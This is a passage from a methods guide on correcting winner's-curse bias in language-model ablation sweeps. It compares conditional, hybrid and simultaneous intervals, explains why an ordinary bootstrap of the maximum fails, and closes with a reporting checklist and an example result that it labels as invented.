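The conditional interval is very wide when the chosen setting barely beats the runner-up. Suppose a result must exceed 10 to be selected. If the true effect is far below 10, the selected results will often be just above 10, so a result of 12 is weak evidence against even very low true effects. The hybrid method of Andrews and colleagues limits the interval's width by combining the conditional method with a stricter simultaneous band, here at 99.5%. In their simulations with 10 and 50 options, hybrid intervals had a shorter median length than simultaneous ones at every true gap they tried.

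The methods also have different guarantees. The conditional interval is correct in 95% of the experiments in which the same setting wins. The hybrid interval and the band are correct 95% of the time averaged over all experiments, whichever setting wins. According to *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the choice depends on the question. A claim about removing four particular directions, made because that setting won, needs the conditional guarantee. The weaker guarantee may be enough for a claim about whatever setting a selection rule picks.

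Bakshi and colleagues shorten conditional intervals by adding randomness to the selection. Their rule usually picks the top setting but sometimes picks a close competitor. The researcher controls the probabilities by choosing how much loss in quality is acceptable. In one simulated example, the older conditional intervals were about six times as long as theirs. The researcher has to accept the random choice even when it isn't the top setting.

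These corrections require an explicit selection rule, so they don't cover a setting that someone picked after looking at a plot. Andrews and colleagues allow the selection score to differ from the reported measure, so a researcher could choose a setting by its difference from the control and report the drop in accuracy. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that the hybrid method relies on normally distributed estimates with known or estimable covariances. Averages over 100 prompts are often close to normal, but accuracy near 0% or 100% is not.

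### Why an ordinary bootstrap of the maximum fails

A simple correction for selection bias underestimates the bias when settings tie. It resamples the questions, finds the largest effect in each resample, and subtracts the average increase over the original maximum from that maximum.

In the earlier example of two tied settings with independent noise and standard errors of 5 points, the true bias was 2.8 points. In any actual sample, one setting will be ahead by chance, and the bootstrap treats that gap as real. If the observed gap is D and the standard error of the difference is τ, the bootstrap estimate of the bias is

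τ × [φ(D/τ) − (D/τ) × (1 − Φ(D/τ))]

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. At D = 0, this gives the correct 2.8 points. But D is almost never zero, and the estimate shrinks as D grows. Averaged over the gaps that chance produces, it is only 1.2 points, or √2 − 1 (41%) of the true bias. Comparing each resample's winner with that same setting's original effect does better, but still recovers only 71%.

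More prompts do not fix this. Using four times as many halves the true bias, the typical gap and the bootstrap estimate, so their ratios stay the same.

Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, proved a general version of this result. When the underlying estimates are approximately normal, the ordinary bootstrap works for a function of them only if the function is differentiable at the true values. The maximum of two effects is not differentiable where they are equal, because raising one of them raises the maximum but lowering it leaves the maximum unchanged. The simultaneous band avoids the problem because its bootstrap compares each setting's resampled effect with that setting's original effect, without selecting the best setting.

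Resampling fewer questions than the original sample contains can repair the bootstrap, because the extra noise makes an accidental gap between settings matter less. Another repair is to test first whether the settings are tied, and both repairs depend on a tuning choice. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (*Valuing Winners*, 2026) simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants, and found that the choice of subsample size could make the correction too large or too small. Leaving the estimate uncorrected worked best when the options differed greatly, and the two-way swap described earlier worked best when they were similar. The hybrid intervals were wider than necessary. These rankings may not hold for a sweep, which has more settings and correlated noise.

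Berman and colleagues also distinguish the true effect of the selected option from that of the truly best option. Researchers studying what one ablation does need to estimate the effect of the selected option. If they want to know how much any setting in the grid could change the model, they need the effect of the truly best option, which held-out data at the chosen setting will tend to underestimate.

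### What a report should contain

A reader needs enough information to repeat the measurement and judge how much the search influenced it:

- **The ablation.** Give the formula, k, λ, the layers and token positions, how the directions were found, and the size of the change relative to the activation's length.
- **The search.** List every setting tried, including any dropped early, with the selection rule and whether the researcher fixed it before seeing results. Plot the whole curve with a simultaneous band.
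- **The data.** State how many questions served each purpose, what stayed together when splitting them, and whether anyone used the test questions more than once.
- **The effect.** Give the score with and without ablation, the number of outcomes that changed in each direction, and the interval. Say which sources of uncertainty the interval includes.
- **The controls.** Describe how the control directions were matched, how many sets were drawn, and the spread of their effects. Include the direct difference between target and control.
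- **Damage and exclusions.** Report general damage at the chosen setting and every question left out of the comparison.
- **Generation and grading.** Name the software, numerical format and decoding method, and check the grader against people. Aamir and Bin Adil's grader agreed with a human on 81% of 200 exchanges. With their ablation software, Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of exchanges even without an ablation, compared with under 1% in their usual software.

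With invented numbers, the main result might read: "Removing four directions (k = 4, λ = 1, layers 12–20, all token positions) lowered accuracy on 100 held-out questions from 84% to 58%. This is a drop of 26 points (95% interval 17 to 35, treating the directions and setting as fixed); 28 answers became wrong and 2 became right. Removing each of 20 variance-matched random subspaces instead lowered accuracy by 1 point on average (range 0 to 3). Removing the four directions lowered accuracy on an unrelated test by 1 point. We chose this setting from 24 using 100 other questions, on which the drop was 29 points."
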